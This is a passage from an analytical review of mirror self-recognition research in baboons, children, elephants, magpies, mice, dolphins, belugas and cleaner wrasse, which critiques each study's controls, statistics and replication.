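When the experimenter shone the laser on a baboon's hand or foot, the baboon touched the dot in 64 per cent of 123 tests. When the dot was on the cheek or ear of a baboon looking into a mirror, the baboon touched it in only one of 135 tests, which covered 51 animals. With the dot on the face and no mirror, a baboon touched it in one of 103 tests, so the mirror made no detectable difference.

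The test on the hands and feet shows that the baboons were interested in the dot, but it is not equivalent to the mirror test. Heyes had argued that chimpanzees probably need less effort and coordination to touch a wrist than to touch the head. In Science News' *Wild baboons don’t recognize themselves in a mirror* (2025), Kohda points out that a laser dot does not follow an animal's movements exactly, so a baboon might see it as a light on the mirror rather than a spot on its own face. Ahmad and colleagues also did not check whether the dot remained visible in the reflection from different angles.

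The baboons had much less mirror experience than Gallup's chimpanzees. Their median recorded exposure before a mirror test was 15 minutes and the maximum was 200, although some may have had more because no camera covered the second mirror. Gallup's chimpanzees spent two or three days facing a mirror before they began to inspect themselves. But the captive monkeys with hundreds of hours of exposure also failed, so a lack of experience is unlikely to be the only reason the baboons did.

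The baboons did seem to understand something about mirrors. Some sat at an angle to the glass, looked at the reflected surroundings and turned round as if to compare the reflection with the real thing. Others were startled when a dominant baboon appeared in the mirror, and looked over their shoulders. These were informal observations, and the startled baboons might have heard the dominant one approaching.

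It is also unclear how much of the baboons' failure is due to their species and how much to living in the wild. Wild chimpanzees given access to a large mirror for three years showed no signs of self-recognition. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that wild animals might stay fascinated by the mirror itself for longer because they encounter it only occasionally. A baboon absorbed in the mirror may pay little attention to a dot.

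### Children who do not touch the mark

Beulah Amsterdam, a clinical child psychologist, devised a mark test for children independently of Gallup and published it in 1972. She put rouge on the child's nose and watched the child in front of a mirror. Towards the end of their first year, children mostly smile and make sounds at their reflection. In the second year, some become coy or avoid it. A few touch the mark at about 18 months, and 65 per cent of the children in Amsterdam's study recognised themselves by the age of two.

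Gallup and colleagues call her version less rigorous than his. Bard, Todd and colleagues note in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that psychologists who study animals followed Gallup's model, while those who study children followed a different one. The studies may therefore have counted different things as recognition, which makes similar ages of self-recognition in chimpanzees and children hard to interpret.

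The usual ages at which children pass the test also come largely from studies of Western families. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* reports that only two of 82 rural Kenyan children passed in a 2011 study by Tanya Broesch and colleagues. Other rural children outside the West also rarely passed or even paid attention to the mark.

The children's experience of mirrors might explain part of this. According to Gallup, people who grow up with impaired vision and then gain sight through an operation at first react to a mirror as if another person were there, though nobody would say they lack a concept of themselves. Upbringing might also matter. In 2012 Joscha Kärtner and colleagues compared toddlers in four cultural settings and found that differences in self-recognition were largely related to how much caretakers emphasised the child's individuality and autonomy.

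Kärtner's result has at least two possible explanations. Parents who encourage independence might help a child form an idea of itself sooner, or they might make it more willing to reach for something odd on its face while an adult is watching. The mark test cannot distinguish these, because a child who recognises itself but does not touch the mark gets the same score as a child who takes its reflection for a stranger.

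Two of the 82 Kenyan children passed (2.4 per cent), as did one of the 51 baboons (2 per cent). There is plenty of other evidence that children of that age and older have a sense of themselves, so a very low pass rate is compatible with self-awareness. The baboons' score alone therefore does not show that they lack it.

Monkeys fail the mark test, and they also do not use mirrors to look at their own bodies, even after months of exposure and even when they are plainly interested in marks they can see directly. This strengthens the case that they do not recognise themselves. Children could be tested in a similar way by putting a mark on the hand as well as the face. If they removed the mark from the hand but left the one on the face, indifference to marks would not explain their failure, although shyness or unfamiliarity with mirrors still might.

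A failure is weaker evidence when few animals are tested. If a third of the animals in a species pass, two chosen at random will both fail about 44 per cent of the time, so a study of two gorillas is weak evidence by itself. The baboons' result would be almost impossible at the same pass rate, but only if wild baboons with brief access to a mirror could pass as readily as captive chimpanzees with long access. Ahmad and colleagues suggest using their laser method on wild and captive chimpanzees with equal mirror exposure. If the captive animals touched the dot and the wild ones did not, something about captivity would be affecting the result, and the baboons' failure would be weaker evidence about their species.

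## Dolphins, elephants, birds, mice and whales

Samples are even smaller outside the primates, and researchers argue more about passes than about failures. Gallup's proposal that self-recognition and empathy evolved together guided the choice of several of these species. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006) reasoned in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* that animals known for helping one another would be good candidates. Dolphins and elephants both hold up injured companions. The magpie team chose a bird that hides food and remembers which other birds were watching.

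### Animals that can touch the mark

An elephant can reach most of its body with its trunk, so it can pass the mark test in the same way as a chimpanzee. An earlier attempt with two Asian elephants had failed, but the mirror was small and out of their reach. Plotnik and colleagues fixed a mirror almost two and a half metres square to a wall at the Bronx Zoo and gave three adult females, Happy, Maxine and Patty, an hour a day in front of it.

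None of the three elephants threatened or greeted her reflection. Maxine and Patty swung their trunks over the wall behind the mirror and tried to climb it, but they did this less each day. All three began to do unusual things in front of the mirror, such as bringing food there to eat. Maxine used her trunk to pull one ear slowly towards the mirror.

On the first marking day, a keeper painted a white cross on the right side of Happy's head and an invisible one on the left. She walked to the mirror, stayed ten seconds and left. Seven minutes later she came back for about a minute. After moving out of view of the mirror, she repeatedly touched the white cross, then returned and touched it again in front of her reflection. She touched her head 12 times while at the mirror or within 90 seconds of leaving it, always on or near the white cross and never near the invisible one.

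The team calculated that such a one-sided result would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, treating each touch as a separate choice of side. But an elephant that has started rubbing one spot will probably keep rubbing it, so the 12 touches may amount to one or two choices, and a single choice would land on the marked side half the time. The team also compared Happy's preference for her right side that day with her head-touching on unmarked days, and the difference was still significant. This comparison accounts for a habitual preference for one side, but it too counts touches from the same burst separately.

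The experiment also lacked a control in which the elephant wore the white cross while the mirror was covered. The zoo would not separate the elephants, and the experimenters feared that a companion would notice the cross and draw attention to it, so they relied on the invisible cross instead. The two paints differed only in their pigment, and only the invisible one might have had a slight smell.

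Happy never passed again. On her second marking day she did not approach the mirror, and on the third she stood in front of it and ignored both crosses. Two months later none of the three elephants touched a mark. Plotnik and colleagues suggest that the animals had learned that the paint was unimportant. They cite Gallup's view that repeated mark tests on one animal are uninterpretable for this reason. If he is right, Happy's later failures are not evidence against her first result, but confirming it would require testing other elephants.

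In the magpie experiment, each of the five birds had eight trials with a coloured or black sticker on its throat. *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)* reports that two of them, Gerti and Goldie, pecked and scratched at the throat significantly more when they had both the coloured sticker and the mirror. They stopped as soon as the sticker came off. A third bird, Schatzi, reached for the mark only twice, too few times to draw a conclusion. Harvey, one of the other two, had at first picked up small objects and posed with them in front of his reflection, flipping his wings as if courting it, but he later attacked it.

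If each of the five birds had a five per cent chance of a significant result by luck, two or more would get one about two per cent of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, as long as the test on each bird was sound. But that test, like the elephant calculation, counted every peck as a separate event.

Manuel Soler and colleagues suspected that the stickers themselves were affecting the results of mark tests. *Mirror-Mark Tests Performed on Jackdaws Reveal Potential Methodological Problems* reports that nine jackdaws pecked at and removed the stickers about as often in front of cardboard as in front of a mirror. The birds could probably feel them on their throat feathers. This does not explain the magpies' result, because Gerti and Goldie almost never touched a coloured sticker when there was no mirror.

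In 2020 Soler's team repeated the magpie experiment with more birds and a very similar procedure. During the exposure period, these magpies also showed more social and self-directed behaviour in front of the mirror than in front of cardboard. In the mark test, however, they directed more behaviour at their own bodies when facing the cardboard, the opposite of the result needed to pass.

The closest replication did not reproduce the two passes of 2008. Its magpies were adults caught in the wild, while the original five had grown up with people. Rearing could matter, as some researchers think it did for the gorilla Koko. Testing hand-raised and wild-caught magpies in the same study could show whether it does.

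Results from other members of the crow family are mixed. Brecht, Müller and Nieder (2020) tested carrion crows, which failed, as they had before, but another team reported that Indian house crows passed. The magpie researchers concluded that magpies understand that the mirror image belongs to their own body, but said they were not claiming human-like self-consciousness.

### Mice that can feel the mark

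Mice do not fit the theory that self-recognition belongs to large-brained, highly social animals. In December 2023 Jun Yokose, Takashi Kitamura and colleagues reported in *Neuron* that black mice with white ink on their foreheads groomed their heads more in front of a mirror. They did so only if they were already used to mirrors and the patch of ink was large. Black ink had no effect. Mice that had grown up alone or among white mice did not respond either.

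The researchers thought that touch was essential. A mouse can feel a large patch of ink on its head, which apparently helps it connect the patch in the mirror with its own body. Touch alone cannot explain the result, because black ink should feel much the same as white. But a mouse that needs touch as well as sight to pass is taking an easier test than the standard one.

The effect of rearing suggests that a mouse must learn what a normal head looks like before a white patch seems odd. Suddendorf and Butler similarly hold that a subject compares its reflection with an expected appearance. But a mouse could form this expectation by looking at other black mice. It might mistake its reflection for a companion with a strange patch, feel something on its own head, and groom.

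The stress of being restrained in a small holder raises a mouse's body temperature. *Are mirrors aversive or rewarding for mice?* (Watanabe, 2023) reports that the rise is smaller when similarly restrained cage mates surround the mouse, and that mirrors have the same effect. This suggests that mice treat reflections as company.

Yokose and colleagues described the behaviour as resembling self-recognition and did not claim that mice are self-aware. They also identified a group of cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that the mice needed for the extra grooming. A later paper on mice, *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice*, calls the mirror results consistent with several features of human self-recognition. That description fits both self-recognition and the simpler explanation.

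### Animals that can only look

Dolphins cannot touch their own heads, so experimenters have to judge whether a dolphin is looking at a mark from how it positions itself. In *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin*, Reiss and Marino (2001) tested two dolphins that already had experience of mirrors. They drew on the animals with black ink or a water-filled marker, or left them alone. According to Scientific American's *Dolphin Self-Recognition Mirrors Our Own*, both animals behaved as the researchers had predicted dolphins that recognised themselves would. They did not react socially to the reflection, they spent longer at the mirror when marked, and they got there sooner when they had felt the marker, whether or not it left ink.

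The speed of approach is a weak measure, since a dolphin may hurry to a mirror because it has just been handled. Science News' *Dolphins may seek selves in mirror images* reports that both dolphins had ignored sham marks before real marking began. If they went to the mirror after later shams, they may have learned that being drawn on sometimes leaves a mark, which would be good evidence that they were checking their bodies. Or they may have learned to expect something interesting in the mirror after the marker touched them.

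Time at the mirror is hard to interpret because a dolphin swimming past always shows the mirror some part of its body, and researchers have to judge whether it did so because that part was marked. To avoid this judgement, Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues (2022), in *Through the looking glass*, put dye around both eyes of four dolphins at two German zoos. In some sessions the dye was transparent on both sides, and in others it was yellow on one side. The dolphins could easily see either eye in the mirror, so the experimenters only had to measure which eye they turned towards it.

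Three of the four dolphins looked in the mirror for longer when they had a yellow mark. The three males usually swam anticlockwise, which exposed the right eye more, but the group's preference reversed when the left eye was yellow. When the right eye was yellow, the dolphins turned it to the mirror more than in the transparent condition, but the difference was not significant. The team also tested whether dolphins simply like looking at yellow marks. At one zoo, where the animals could watch each other through a net, neither dolphin looked longer at a companion with yellow dye.

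The fourth dolphin, Darwin, did not use the mirror. He lay just below the surface and turned his yellow eye upwards, as if using the surface as a mirror. Loth and colleagues call this intriguing but point out that a dolphin close to a flat surface sees through it directly overhead and could not see its own head there, though ripples might give it brief glimpses. If Darwin could not see the mark, he must have been responding to something else, perhaps a slight difference in how the two dyes felt. That difference could also have affected the dolphins that used the mirror.

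### The belugas of 2001

Reiss also worked on *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, published in May 2026, which analyses video that her team recorded between February and November 2001 of four whales living together at the New York Aquarium. Each whale had about 27 hours with the mirror and 23 with a transparent sheet of plastic in its place. Kathy and Marina rarely came near either. Natasha, aged 21, and her seven-year-old daughter Maris spent more time at the mirror than at the plastic, though even Maris was at the mirror for only 5.4 per cent of the time.

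The plastic sheet was a poor control because it reflected some light, more on some days than on others. Maris made unusual head movements in front of it before she had ever seen the mirror. Natasha showed four behaviours in front of it that the researchers class as self-directed, all in one session after she had used the mirror. The researchers suggest that the mirror had taught her to notice fainter reflections. If so, the plastic cannot show what she would do without any reflection.

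The beluga team filmed the whales through a one-way mirror. Loth and colleagues warn against such mirrors because, in their pilot tests, dolphins that came close could sometimes see through them, and the behaviour that other teams call self-directed seemed to occur at those times. The beluga team kept the space behind the mirror dark and sent a diver to check that it looked opaque from the pool. These precautions reduce the problem, but the diver could not check every angle and light level over ten months.

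The researchers' strongest evidence before the mark test was a set of behaviours including barrel rolls, opening the mouth and biting bubbles. Bubble-biting made up half of Maris's 68 self-directed events and about a third of Natasha's 35. Captive belugas often play with bubbles anyway. Maris never bit bubbles in front of the plastic, so the mirror had an effect, but a whale might also enjoy playing in front of what it takes for another whale.

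The team then tested Natasha and Maris with black lipstick, because ink would not stick to their skin. To pass, a whale had to turn the marked area towards the mirror. In Natasha's first test, the mark was on the right of her forehead, where she would have seen it while facing the mirror head-on. She did face the mirror, but the researchers did not count this because she had not turned the mark specifically towards it. In the second test, she looked once with the marked side towards the mirror, and they did not count that either. These decisions were cautious, but they were also judgements, and the researchers did not say how many looks would have been enough.

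The researchers counted the third test as a pass. With a mark behind her right ear, Natasha visited the mirror 14 times in the half-hour after feeding and spent 220 seconds there, compared with 23 seconds before the marking. She turned the marked area to the mirror for 85 per cent of that time, compared with 35 per cent before. She also fetched a hoop from across the pool and released it in front of the mirror, which she did in no other session.

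Two details weaken this result. Natasha preferred her right eye, using it for nine of her ten sideways looks at the mirror in the first eight mirror sessions, so she would often have shown the mirror a mark behind her right ear without meaning to. The 35 per cent figure allows for this, but it comes from only 23 seconds at the mirror. She had also swum nine laps and pressed the marked area against the mirror on six of them before she first turned to look at it. She might have done this because she could feel the mark.

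The sham tests are the main evidence against this explanation. Natasha had 15 sham tests at the mirror before the real marks began and two afterwards, and Maris had six. Neither turned the sham-marked area to the mirror in any of them.

### One pass in thirteen tests

Natasha passed one of her 14 mark tests, though the researchers could not analyse one of the others because its tape had deteriorated. Maris passed none of her 15. On her fifth, she turned the right area to the mirror, but the team did not count it because no mark was visible on the video.

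Suppose that a whale with no self-recognition has a five per cent chance of seeming to pass any one test. Over 13 tests, it would have a 49 per cent chance of seeming to pass at least once. Over all 28 tests on the two whales, the chance of at least one apparent pass would be 76 per cent. With a one per cent chance per test, these figures would fall to 12 and 25 per cent.

The real chance of a false pass is unknown. Natasha had none in 17 analysed mirror tests with sham marks, which suggests that the chance is not large, but 17 tests are too few to distinguish one per cent from five. She also had 13 analysed mirror tests with real marks and seemed to pass one of them. If the kind of mark made no difference, a single pass in those 30 tests would fall among the real marks 43 per cent of the time.

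These sums count every test as a fair opportunity, but most were not. After being marked, Natasha came to the mirror in only the first three tests. Staying away from a mirror is not a failure to recognise herself in it, so her record is better described as one pass in three opportunities than one in 13. The sums also leave out how strongly she behaved in the third test. A researcher can reasonably disregard the sums if they think her 14 visits and the hoop were too unusual to be an accident, but the evidence is then a single striking half-hour, which is hard to evaluate without another like it.

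The researchers suggest that Natasha may have lost interest after her pass, as some chimpanzees do. This could explain her results in the later tests, but not why she failed the first two, when the marks were newest to her.

### Gallup and Anderson's standards

Gallup and James Anderson have objected to claims of this kind for years. They base their standards on what Gallup saw chimpanzees do. Before it is marked, an animal should use the mirror, without training, to explore parts of its body it cannot otherwise see. It should then respond to a mark it could not have felt, smelled or seen directly, and the response should have no plausible explanation other than self-recognition. More than one or two animals should do this, and other researchers should be able to repeat the result. In a 2020 review, prompted partly by claims about the cleaner wrasse, a fish, they concluded that only humans,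 chimpanzees and orangutans had clearly met these standards.

By these standards, the elephant evidence falls short because it comes from one animal, Happy, on one day. The magpie evidence falls short because the replication failed, and the mouse evidence because the mice could feel the mark. The main difficulty with dolphins and belugas is that nobody can be sure what a turn of the body means. According to Loth and colleagues, Gallup and Anderson also found it odd that dolphins in earlier studies kept inspecting a mark that had no consequences.

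Defenders reply that some of these requirements are based on what primates can do. The clearest example is touching the mark, which a whale cannot do. Reiss and her co-authors argue that self-directed behaviour might be enough for animals without hands, and Gallup wrote in 1994 that such behaviour is itself evidence of self-recognition. But a chimpanzee picking its teeth at a mirror is much easier to interpret than a beluga biting bubbles.

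Interest in marks also varies between species. Primates groom particular spots on their bodies, while elephants throw dust and mud over themselves, so Plotnik and colleagues think a dab of paint may be trivial to an elephant. Gallup and Anderson's expectation that interest should fade quickly may likewise apply only to chimpanzees. Magpies kept pecking until the sticker came off, and the researchers point out that feathers matter more to a bird's survival than a patch of hair does to a chimpanzee's. The dolphins in the 2022 study may still fit the expectation, since they looked for an average of only a second and a half at a time.

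Mirror studies need proper controls and repeated results whether or not the animal has hands or grooms itself, and most of these studies fall short on at least one. Explanations based on an animal's habits can also be too flexible. If elephants do not care about paint, that would account for Maxine and Patty's failure, but it makes Happy's 12 touches harder to explain. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance what would count as a pass or a failure for each species. Loth and colleagues came closest to this, because a dolphin that turned the wrong eye to the mirror would have counted against their hypothesis.

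## The cleaner wrasse experiments

The cleaner wrasse, which helped to prompt Gallup and Anderson's review, is a blue and black reef fish about as long as a finger. It eats parasites, dead skin and mucus off larger fish, called clients, and may deal with clients 3,000 times a day. This makes it good at noticing small dark spots on skin. It has no hands, but like many fish it scrapes its body on rocks or sand to get rid of parasites. Masanori Kohda and his colleagues in Osaka therefore expected that a wrasse that found a mark on itself would respond in a way they could count.

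### The first study and its critics

For *If a fish can pass the mark test* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues kept ten wild-caught wrasse in separate tanks, each with a mirror along one wall. Seven attacked their reflections at first. Over the next few days, these seven began to dash along the mirror or swim upside down in front of it, which other wrasse did not do when they faced a real fish through clear glass. The remaining three were rarely aggressive and made few of these movements.

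The researchers then anaesthetised the fish at night and injected a one-by-two-millimetre speck of gel under the skin. They used transparent gel first, as a sham mark, and brown gel a few days later. Four fish were marked on the throat, where they could see the marks only in the mirror. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all, and only when they had both the brown mark and the mirror. Four other fish had marks on the head and also scraped more, but the team did not count this because three of them had scraped their faces before getting a coloured mark.

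The early stages did not predict which fish would scrape. The fish that scraped its throat most, 16 times, was one of the three that had shown little aggression and few unusual movements. The fish that never scraped had made 52 unusual movements, more than any other throat-marked fish. With only four fish this could be chance, but it is a reason to be cautious about using the stages to decide which animals are ready for a mark.

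The team concluded that the wrasse had met the criteria of the mark test but that this did not make them self-aware. Alex Jordan, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the test is "probably not testing for self-awareness."

Gallup, who reviewed the paper for a journal, suggested that the scraping might be a signal to the fish in the mirror, as a person might point at their own chin to tell someone else that they have mustard on theirs. Jordan called this far-fetched. Gallup and Reiss also objected that the brown mark looked like a parasite, to which wrasse react instinctively.

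De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, made two further objections. Scraping is a stereotyped movement that many fish make without a mirror, so it is weaker evidence than a chimpanzee exploring its own mouth. The injected gel might also irritate the skin. The sham mark showed that irritation alone did not cause scraping, but the fish might have needed to feel a slight irritation as well as see the mark. Rhesus macaques normally fail the mark test, but they will use a mirror to groom around a surgical implant on their heads, which they can both see and feel. De Waal therefore placed the wrasse at the level of monkeys. He conceded that a fish would not be expected to scrape itself if it took its reflection for another fish.

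The 2019 experiment had already partly answered the objection about instinct. A cleaner that sees a parasite on another fish bites it, so a simple reflex should have made the wrasse bite the mirror. The team also put brown marks on the mirror, and the fish neither tried to remove them nor scraped themselves.

### Marks that look like parasites

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) responded to criticisms of the first study in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*. Students who had not worked on that study repeated it with eight new fish. All eight scraped their throats, but only when they had a brown mark and a mirror. They scraped the rest of their bodies at the same rate throughout, so they had not just become more restless.

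To test for irritation, the researchers injected the gel about three millimetres deep into six other fish, which scraped their throats equally often with and without a mirror. The 14 fish with the standard shallow mark never scraped in a total of 28 hours without a mirror. The standard mark therefore does not itch enough to cause scraping by itself, although a fainter sensation could still contribute.

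Another experiment tested Gallup's suggestion about signalling. The team marked six fish that had already passed and let them see one another in pairs through clear glass. None scraped in two hours. If scraping were a message to a fish with something on its throat, or a reflex at the sight of a parasite on any fish, some of them should have scraped. However, a fish can see its neighbour's throat only when the neighbour tilts upwards, so these fish may have seen the mark less often than they would have in a mirror.

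Gallup and Anderson had proposed moving the mirror as a control. Two macaques that had grown used to a mirror became aggressive again when someone moved it to another side of the cage. Six wrasse stayed calm when the researchers put them in a new tank and showed them a mirror at one end, then at the other. The researchers acknowledge that the fish might merely have got used to one particular "other" fish.

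The best-known experiment in the paper varied the colour of the mark. Each of six fish received a green, a blue and a brown mark, two nights apart. All six scraped at the brown mark, and none scraped at the green or blue. The group's 2025 review reports five fish per colour, but the original paper describes the same six fish in every condition. Every fish received the brown mark last, when it had already had more injections than for the other colours. This probably made little difference, because the six scraped at about the same rate as the eight fish in the repeat of the original test.

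Kohda and colleagues count 37 of 38 wrasse as having passed the test with a brown mark. They point out that if they had chosen blue, they would have concluded that the species cannot recognise itself. Because nearly all other mark tests have used marks that mean nothing to the animal, they suspect many failures are false negatives and want researchers to repeat the tests with marks that matter to each species.

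This suspicion is reasonable for animals that ignore marks anywhere on their bodies, but it does not explain the wild baboons or the gorillas, which ignored only the marks on their faces. One team had already tried a meaningful mark on marmosets, small monkeys that can use a mirror to find food. When the team dabbed them with chocolate cream, the marmosets tried to eat it off the mirror. Kohda and colleagues find this puzzling, since a marmoset should be afraid to eat off a stranger's head, but they accept that it probably shows that marmosets do not recognise their own faces.

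A critic can also argue from the colour result that the wrasse respond to parasites and not to changes in themselves. Gallup's chimpanzees touched red dye that resembled nothing familiar to them. The wrasse left the blue and green marks alone and spent no more time showing their throats to the mirror than when they had no mark, though an animal that knew its own appearance might at least inspect a blue spot on its throat. On this view, the wrasse's pass rate of 97 per cent, against about a third in chimpanzees, looks more like a reflex than curiosity.

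Defenders of the experiments argue that fish are rarely curious, but that nearly all of them want to get rid of parasites. Both sides can therefore explain why fish respond only to brown marks and why almost every fish does so. They disagree about whether the wrasse connects the parasite with its own body, and comparing mark colours cannot settle that.

### Photographs

The 2023 study, *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, addresses this question more directly. Before seeing a mirror, ten wrasse attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers about equally, around 25 times in five minutes. After passing the mark test, they still attacked strangers about 20 times but their own photograph only 1.4 times on average.

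The researchers then combined faces and bodies from different fish. A wrasse attacked about twice when it saw its own face on a stranger's body and 19 times when it saw a stranger's face on its own body. The fish were evidently responding to the face rather than the body.

A photograph does not move, so the fish cannot be using kinaesthetic-visual matching while it looks at one, although it may have formed the memory it is using through such matching. The researchers suggest that a wrasse first works out that its reflection moves when it does, and only then learns what its own face looks like.

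A wrasse that had spent days facing its reflection might leave that face alone because it was familiar, without knowing whose it was. Territorial fish often tolerate a neighbour that stays in its place but attack one that leaves and comes back, so the team used this behaviour to test the possibility. They made a photograph familiar as a neighbour, removed it for a day and then returned it. Eight fish attacked the neighbour's face about nine times, a stranger's face about 17 times and their own 1.5 times. This control works only if the neighbour's face had become as familiar as the fish's own, which it may not have, because the reflection had been an unusually constant and predictable neighbour.

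The last experiment is the hardest to explain away. The team took eight wrasse that were familiar with mirrors but had never been marked, and showed each one a photograph of itself with a brown spot on the throat. Six scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked photograph of itself or a marked photograph of a familiar fish.

The fish had nothing on their throats, so de Waal's objection about irritation does not apply. The spot was also plainly visible in the photograph of the familiar fish, which makes up for the weakness of the experiment with live neighbours. If the three photographs were shown for equal times and each of the six fish had scraped its throat while viewing one of them at random, the chance that all six would do so while viewing the marked photograph of themselves is about one in 700.

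The scraping was not vigorous, however. One fish accounted for 14 of the 22 scrapes, and three scraped only once. Because the result depends on a few brief movements, it is important to repeat the experiment with more fish and with observers who do not know which photograph is being shown.

If the result holds, a wrasse scrapes its own body in response to a spot on a fish with the face it knows from the mirror. It might be thinking "that's me", or it might only have learned from the mirror that whatever happens to that fish also happens to its own body. Even the second explanation involves much more than a reflex response to parasites.

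### Judging a rival's size

Kobayashi and his colleagues worried that a stored face might be a by-product of the wrasse's skill at recognising other fish, so they turned to body size, which decides most contests between wrasse. They showed photographs of strangers to 15 fish. The strangers were ten per cent larger than the subject, the same size, or ten per cent smaller. Eight fish then spent a week with a mirror and passed the mark test, while the other seven had no mirror. All 15 then saw a new set of photographs.

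At first the fish spread their fins as they approached photographs of every size, which the team counted as aggression. After a week with the mirror, eight fish did this for less time with the larger and same-sized photographs than with the smaller ones. The seven fish without a mirror remained as aggressive as before. A partition prevented the fish from seeing the mirror and a photograph at once, so the researchers concluded that the mirror group remembered their own size.

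The eight fish also swam back and forth between photograph and mirror, most often when the photograph showed a larger fish. The researchers interpret this as the fish checking their own size before deciding whether to fight. They infer that the wrasse have a mental image of their bodies, as well as standards, intentions and goals, and call the wrasse the first non-human animal shown to have private self-awareness.

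The statistics do not fully support this conclusion. The full analysis did not find that the mirror's effect depended on photograph size. An effect of size appeared when the team analysed the mirror group's second session by itself, where size accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in behaviour and differences between individual fish accounted for 74 per cent.

The wrasse's behaviour can also be explained without self-awareness. A wrasse that takes its reflection for a rival spends a week facing an opponent its own size, and could remember that opponent and avoid fish that are as big or bigger. Its trips to the mirror might be a retreat towards a familiar companion, much as mice seem to find mirrors calming. The researchers doubt that the wrasse were simply fleeing, because they kept returning to the photograph, but an animal torn between a threat and a companion might also go back and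 forth. A mirror that makes fish look larger than they are would help distinguish these explanations, because a wrasse that uses the mirror to judge its own size should then pick fights with fish that are too big for it.

### Marking the fish before they see a mirror

In the 2022 study, the researchers also marked nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror. They predicted that if scraping depended on self-recognition, these fish would scrape less than experienced ones. The inexperienced fish scraped at about a fifth of the rate, but five of the nine still scraped within two hours. The team wrote that the result could serve as evidence for or against self-recognition. Gallup's two marked chimpanzees without mirror experience are a weak comparison, because he watched them for only 30 minutes.

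*Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (2025) repeated the procedure with nine more fish and recorded the order of events. Seven attacked the reflection, typically for less than ten minutes, and then mostly kept away from it. All nine later approached the mirror and gazed at it while leaning or lining themselves up with it. Six scraped their throats within two hours, the fastest about half an hour after first seeing the mirror. Another scraped later, and two never did.

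The researchers now interpret early scraping as evidence that wrasse recognise themselves quickly, and infer that the fish were self-aware before they saw a mirror. This has some support, because no fish scraped until it had stopped attacking and testing the reflection, whereas a reflex to the sight of a parasite might have appeared during the fighting. But fish may not scrape while they are fighting, whatever the cause of the scraping.

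In 2019 and 2022 the team had called dashing and upside-down swimming, which peaked on about the third to fifth day, contingency testing. In the 2025 study the fish did such things only after their first scrape, so the team renamed them "mirror-exploring" and used "contingency testing" for the leaning and gazing instead. This may be right, but the team now interprets each behaviour according to whether it came before or after the first scrape, so the stages can no longer serve as independent evidence that scraping shows recognition.

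All nine fish had a brown mark, and none had a sham mark. An explanation by Shumpei Sogawa, the study's first author, makes the lack of a sham mark more of a problem. *Cleaner Wrasse Use Dropped Food to Probe How Mirrors Work* (2026), a press account, reports that he thinks the marked fish already know that something unusual is on their bodies and connect it with what they then see in the mirror. If so, the wrasse can feel the standard mark after all, as de Waal suspected, and touch may partly explain how quickly they responded. This would not undermine the photograph experiment.

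According to the press account, three of the fish picked up bits of shrimp on the third and fourth days, carried them 10 to 25 centimetres up and dropped them close to the mirror. They followed the shrimp down, touching the glass with their mouths. The researchers believe the fish were using an outside object to find out how the mirror works, and compare them to dolphins that blow bubbles in front of mirrors.

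A wrasse might also drop food by accident and then peck at both the shrimp and its reflection. The team filmed five fish without a mirror for comparison, but only for two hours. That is too short to rule out accidental drops, since only three of nine fish showed the behaviour over five days. Even if the fish were investigating the mirror, they were learning about reflections of shrimp, and Itakura's macaques learned to use reflections but never passed the mark test.

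### Private self-awareness and its origin

In 2019, Kohda and colleagues denied that passing the mirror test showed self-awareness. They now argue that a wrasse that recognises its own photograph must have a mental image of itself, and therefore has private self-awareness, Morin's term for attention to one's inner states.

Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, replied that other mechanisms, including some that nobody has thought of, might explain the photograph results, and that the study offers no direct evidence of a mental image. Even if the fish had one, he argued, it would be one tiny aspect of private self-awareness.

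His second point seems decisive against the stronger claim. The wrasse almost certainly store information about their own faces, but they also store information about their neighbours' faces, and a memory of a neighbour is just as hidden from observers as a memory of oneself. As with other mental capacities, a fish can use such a memory without attending to it. An intermediate reading fits the evidence better. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* distinguishes a minimal sense of the difference between oneself and the world from an awareness of one's body as a persisting object, and suggests that the mark test plausibly requires the latter. The photograph experiments support something like this bodily awareness in the wrasse, but they do not show whether the fish reflect on their own minds.

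The group's hypothesis about evolution rests on the stronger claim, that wrasse have private self-awareness. If wrasse, mammals and birds all have it, either it evolved several times or they inherited it from a common ancestor, a fish that lived about 450 million years ago. Kohda and colleagues favour inheritance. The wrasse has an average-sized brain for its body, so brain size cannot explain why the species that pass the mirror test would have evolved the ability separately, and they see no ecological explanation either. Another review from the group, *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, cites the number of bony fishes that can tell faces apart as further support for an early origin.

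The argument requires most failures on the mark test to be false negatives, since otherwise a great many species must have lost the ability. Kohda and colleagues defend this by proposing that any animal that uses a mirror as a tool already recognises itself. This would make Itakura's macaques self-aware, and it conflicts with their concession about the marmosets. They also mention a possible reason for separate evolution, the wrasse's complex interactions with its clients. Face recognition is weak evidence for either side, because paper wasps also recognise faces and presumably evolved the ability independently of fish.

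Wrasse that do not clean other fish would be a useful comparison. They should have the ability if it came from an ancient ancestor, but probably not if it came from cleaning. Before turning to cleaners, Jordan's team tested cichlids, another family of social fish, and the cichlids failed. Their failure is some evidence against an ancient origin, although it may be another false negative.

All of the experiments described here come from the same Osaka laboratory, with some collaborators elsewhere. Every demonstration of self-recognition in cleaner fish that the team listed in November 2025 was its own. The 2022 repeat used new students, but Kohda, who knew what the fish were expected to do, checked their counts of throat-scraping. Gallup and Anderson's demand for independent repetition therefore remains unmet. The photograph mark test would be the most valuable experiment for another group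 to attempt. It needs no injections, and it would be difficult to explain as a reflex if a fish scraped its throat when shown a marked photograph of itself but not one of a familiar fish.

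## Animals trained to pass

The cleaner wrasse had no training before the mark test. Other researchers have taught animals to pass it, usually by rewarding them with food (reinforcement). If rewards can teach an animal to use a mirror to find a mark on its own body, finding the mark does not by itself show that the animal has a self-concept. A critic can ask whether chimpanzees learned to do it in much the same way. The same worry applies to language models that developers have trained to identify their own text.

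### Skinner's pigeons

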